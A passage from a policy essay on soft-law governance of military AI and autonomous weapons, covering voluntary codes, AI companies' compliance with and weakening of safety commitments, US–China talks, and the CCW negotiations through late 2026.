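Codes are potentially the most inclusive, because engineers, companies and campaigners can all help to write them. Dialogues between officials leave most people out, and rival armies negotiating a CBM would probably not consult the farmers who live within range of the sentries. Inviting written comments only partly solves this. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) welcomed the United Nations' open calls for views on military AI, but found too little transparency about how far the submissions shape the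 final reports. Some technical experts never hear of the calls, and organisations in poorer countries often lack the staff to respond.

The instruments are weakest at assessment. Arvia can count Belmar's robots and read its regulations, but it most needs to know which mode the robots are in. Among the soft-law options, only the visible withdrawal reliably shows this. A framework convention might eventually do so through a binding protocol.

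### Precepts, coordinating committees and a survey

George Lucas, one of the article's eleven authors, tried to write the kind of code that it had only described. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) offered eleven precepts as a summary of an emerging consensus and invited others to correct them. He credited Marchant and colleagues with proposing soft law in place of a rush towards "unenforceable treaties", although they had forecast its use rather than recommended it.

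The fifth precept sets what Lucas calls the modified "Arkin test", which allows an army to use an autonomous system in place of people if the system obeys the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances. For example, if soldiers on Arvia's border wrongly open fire in one encounter out of 1,000, the robot must do so no more often. The tenth precept requires engineers to measure human performance in advance. If a robot would improve compliance and reduce the risk to soldiers, Lucas considers its use morally required. Yet the sixth precept, which he credits to the ICRAC co-founder Peter Asaro, forbids delegating the decision to attack solely to a machine "in the absence of human oversight". A robot that passed the test would still need a supervisor, and Lucas does not specify whether one soldier watching twenty robots would be enough.

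Several of the precepts rely on hard law. Manufacturers would pay for accidental harm under product liability law, and Lucas wanted prosecutors to be able to treat reckless design as a war crime or as criminal negligence. Everyone working on the systems would have to attend a seminar of at least eight hours and sign the precepts before continuing. Government buyers would write the performance benchmarks into contracts. Lucas therefore seems to have understood that a code needs financial and legal backing.

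The claim of consensus is harder to accept, because supporters of a ban were parties to the debate Lucas was summarising. He dismissed their proposals, including those of ICRAC and Human Rights Watch, as premature and ill informed. He also rejected Wendell Wallach's view that lethal autonomous weapons, like rape and biological weapons, are wrong in themselves. Lucas doubted the analogy and thought that critics had largely discredited the objection about accountability. He conceded that if Wallach were right, the weapons' defenders could not rely on Lucas's first precept, that a lawful mission stays lawful when a machine replaces a person.

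To address the problem of competing codes, Marchant and Wallach (2013), in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, proposed a "governance coordination committee" for each new technology, "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". They developed the plan in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where they compared the committee to an orchestra conductor. It would track existing rules and voluntary programmes, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials and critics together. It would look for soft solutions first and recommend legislation only if those proved impossible or insufficient. It could also press an industry to regulate itself by warning that the alternative would probably be more bureaucratic.

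Their closest precedent was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which published research on risks and guidance on handling nanomaterials. Industry members paid most of its costs through fees of $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. The council had already stopped operating when Marchant and Wallach wrote. A committee of this kind could tell Arvia and Belmar that their codes conflict, but it could not decide which one prevails. It also could not threaten them with legislation, because no legislature has authority over both states.

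Marchant later surveyed soft law for artificial intelligence with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher at Arizona State University. Their scoping review, described in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, mapped 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019 but did not test whether they worked. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Principles, recommendations and strategies made up 79% of the total, according to a companion article, *Soft law 2.0*. Only 23 programmes were professional guidelines or codes of conduct, and 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans.

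The count ends before companies released the chatbots that made AI a mass product, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also measured what programmes contained on paper, which could include a committee that never met. Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, called such measures "inherently imperfect" because nobody can directly enforce them. Gutierrez and Marchant concluded that programmes need incentives from the start, such as access to grants or insurance, or the chance to avoid stricter law. Video game publishers, for instance, created their own age ratings to keep the government from intervening.

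### Whether AI companies keep voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well 16 companies complied with eight promises that the American government first obtained in 2023. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

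Some of them may have kept their promises without publishing proof, particularly on security, where secrecy can be sensible. Most of the promises did not require publication, and nobody had set up monitoring. The scores therefore measure demonstrated compliance, which is the only evidence a suspicious outsider has.

A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not done so.

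*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the twelve published policies are often too vague to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. It scored them against risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was about 18%. The companies also decide for themselves what counts as safe, judge their own compliance and change the rules on their own, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

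Marchant and colleagues counted easy revision among the advantages of soft law, and cited a set of nanotechnology guidelines that its drafters had updated six times. But easy revision can also let companies weaken their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the AI companies' policies, commitment by commitment, and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of research "from 2020–2024 rates", such as a doubling. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its levels.

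Where companies published an account of their revisions, readers could not clearly identify 64% of significant changes from it, counting new commitments. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment is enough. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the weakening may be a reasonable response to new knowledge, but readers need to be able to find a change to judge whether it was justified.

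Hard law now backs these policies in California and the European Union. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a revised framework, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change, and signatories to the EU's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu found no improvement after the Californian law took effect. Readers could not clearly identify 60% of changes before it and 67% afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show much about the law's effect. A binding rule helps only if it requires the right information, and neither regime requires companies to list every change, which is one likely reason Zhu found no improvement.

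These companies publish their policies online, so Zhu could compare the old text with the new. Armies usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so if Belmar loosened the rules for its sentries, Arvia would probably have no earlier version for comparison.

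## What states have done since 2011

Governments have now tried all four kinds of soft law that Marchant and colleagues described. They began with codes, and the United States issued the first one in 2012.

### Codes and declarations

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. It requires senior officials to review most of them twice, before development and before fielding. Crew-supervised defences, such as Aegis when it shoots at incoming missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The department reissued the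 directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment.

The directive is firmer than most codes because American officials have to obey it. But it gives other countries no right to complain, and the department can rewrite it without asking anyone. It has changed procedure, since programme managers now need signatures they did not need before 2012. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed any weapon, because the Pentagon does not publish the results of the reviews.

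Rival powers first agreed on a common code in November 2019, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under the principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire autonomous ones. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2022), several governments wrote that the principles and later proposals share a common core, which is that international humanitarian law applies in full and that nobody should develop or use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with it. A government that believes its weapons are lawful can accept this without changing anything. In September 2026 India was still asking for a forum in which states could discuss how they apply the principles at home.

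The United States attempted something more detailed in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to train the people who use these systems and to be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to publish appropriate information about what they have done, and each decides for itself what is appropriate. The February version had included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that provision in the revision. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia or China.

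A series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM, produced the other main declarations. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China backed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more specific "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

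This trend fits poorly with the article's forecast that governments would readily accept soft law because they give up little by doing so. The Spanish document was no more binding than the earlier ones, so a dislike of legal duties alone cannot explain why the two leading military powers stayed out.

### Heyns's moratorium and the influence of the article

In 2013 the UN investigator Christof Heyns proposed a much stronger informal measure, asking every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring, deploying and using LARs until governments had agreed on an international framework. When the UN Human Rights Council debated his report that May, Britain opposed the idea and considered existing law sufficient. No major military power adopted such a moratorium.

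The debate led to talks. Later in 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on the weapons, and they held one each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The campaign for a ban was also pressing for talks by then, so the talks were not due to Heyns alone.

Heyns's report is the best evidence that the 2011 article reached diplomats. In its section on restrictive regimes, Heyns cites the article for the argument that a rule aimed at the technology may be misplaced and that regulators should look at intent or use. He also lists the six activities that the article says a treaty can restrict, from acquisition to use. Heyns borrowed largely from the article's analysis of treaties. His own recommendation went well beyond the limited pause on deployment that Marchant and colleagues had mentioned as a possible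 confidence-building measure.

The only evidence that the article influenced the later codes is that they resemble what it proposed. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the eleven principles cites it, and governments that distrust treaties had their own reasons to prefer voluntary rules. Arkin, who co-wrote the article, debated ICRAC co-founder Noel Sharkey at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014. But Arkin was already well known for his work on robots that obey the laws of war, so his participation reflects his own standing more than the article's influence.

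### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China, the two countries whose choices matter most, have also talked directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. After a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

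Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks.

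Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to the November understanding. "Involved" could mean that a soldier approves each attack, or only that an officer chose the area where a drone may seek and attack targets. The 2024 agreement was narrower but clearer, and both sides put it in writing. The incident channel could be more useful than the promise if it covers military accidents.

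### The framework convention that already existed

The CCW is already a framework convention, with its limits on particular weapons in separate protocols, so governments did not need to create one for autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that states have added five protocols, the most recent in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. The members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of the 128 can block a new protocol.

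In 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties. By 2022 its members disagreed about what it should produce. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that archives the group's papers, lists two rival proposals from that year. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a set of "principles and good practices", while ten governments, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a roadmap to a new protocol. Soft law was by then competing with a treaty for the group's time, a risk that Marchant and colleagues had acknowledged.

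The parties reached the compromise at a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 November 2023. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) recalls that they told the experts to "further consider and formulate", by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore discuss the content of the rules for three years without settling whether the rules would bind anyone.

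The members met for 30 days in all, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to the parties the following week, in a session for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript. The members had agreed for the first time on what characterises a lethal autonomous weapon. They also agreed that "control and human judgment" are needed to comply with the law, and they agreed on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

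Many of those who praised the report at that session also complained about what it left out. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft had contained, and thought the experts had weakened the prohibitions. Mexico felt the lack of firmer provisions on preventing bias. Austria blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute.

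### What the main participants wanted

Russia told the September session that IHL already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It thought the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions".

The United States was less blunt. It asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and accepted that an instrument might eventually result. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law, calling this a "confidence building and transparency measure". Marchant and colleagues had suggested a similar exchange, but they hoped it would help states verify a future agreement, and the American proposal included no verification.

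Britain, France and Germany took different positions. Britain wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and did not ask for negotiations. France said the mandate could be one to negotiate, but that it would work with others on whatever could achieve consensus. Germany spoke of deepening work on "a meaningful instrument". On 22 October, France and Germany joined about 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

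The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, asked for the most. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it urged the experts to keep every element in the draft and add others, and it asked governments to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027. Its main concern is that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

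Singapore made the best case for waiting. It also hoped for binding rules but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective unless the states most capable of building the weapons joined. Anderson and colleagues had made much the same point in 2014. But if a treaty has to wait for those states, they can postpone it indefinitely by saying they are not ready.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was to chair the committee dealing with the subject at the Review Conference. In September, Peru asked for a mandate bold enough to make progress and balanced enough to attract wide support. On 23 October, Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. A plan from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama was faster, with 25 days of negotiation and a draft in 2027.

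On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so the result overstates support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. The American vote was a change in policy, since the United States had supported the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023.

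### How "negotiate" left the text

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but delegates then rewrote it repeatedly behind closed doors.

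The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. The table traces the wording using that account.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
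| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
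| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", repeated the language of the 2023 mandate, so the experts would have had to do again what they had just done. Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, who were already working under a framework convention. Supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol overnight, hoping to keep negotiations. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the full name of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

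Løvold's reports of the closed-door talks are partly second-hand, but news coverage supports their outline. Euronews published *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) on the Friday. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The American role is harder to establish than the Russian one. The United States had clearly opposed a treaty mandate, but by Løvold's account Russia rejected the last compromise.

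Dropping the word "negotiate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee was instructed to draft a convention, whereas the CCW experts are not, and because they decide by consensus, Russia or the United States can insist on voluntary guidelines at the end. The new mandate is still a small advance on the 2023 one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

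Those who want a treaty have two other routes. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, an option that Panama raised in September. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members willing to negotiate in the expert group, just over half of the 128 parties, but some of them may not be willing to call a conference over Russian and American objections. The conference might also decide by consensus, in which case Russia and the United States could block the protocol there.

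The second route is to leave the CCW, as the landmine campaign did in 1996. Løvold thinks serious supporters of regulation now have to do this, but they might not all go. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea and India also feared competing sets of rules.

### Autonomy in combat

Armies began to use autonomous weapons while diplomats were still discussing them. In August 2026 the ICRC described the weapons as "already a reality". Deen reports growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran and in African civil wars. The Associated Press was more cautious, citing activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few instances but have not been widely deployed.

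These accounts differ partly because people use "autonomous" loosely. Deen's list mostly covers drones, many of which a pilot steers to the target. In Ukraine, pilots commonly pick a target on a screen, and software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link. Diplomats would not call this an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. But a drone that can follow a vehicle without a pilot already has much of what it needs to choose and attack one on its own.

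Marchant and colleagues hoped that governments would settle how to control LARs before anyone deployed them. The CCW talks began early, in 2014, but had produced no binding rule by 2026. Under the latest mandate, armies have until at least 2028 to come to rely on the weapons.
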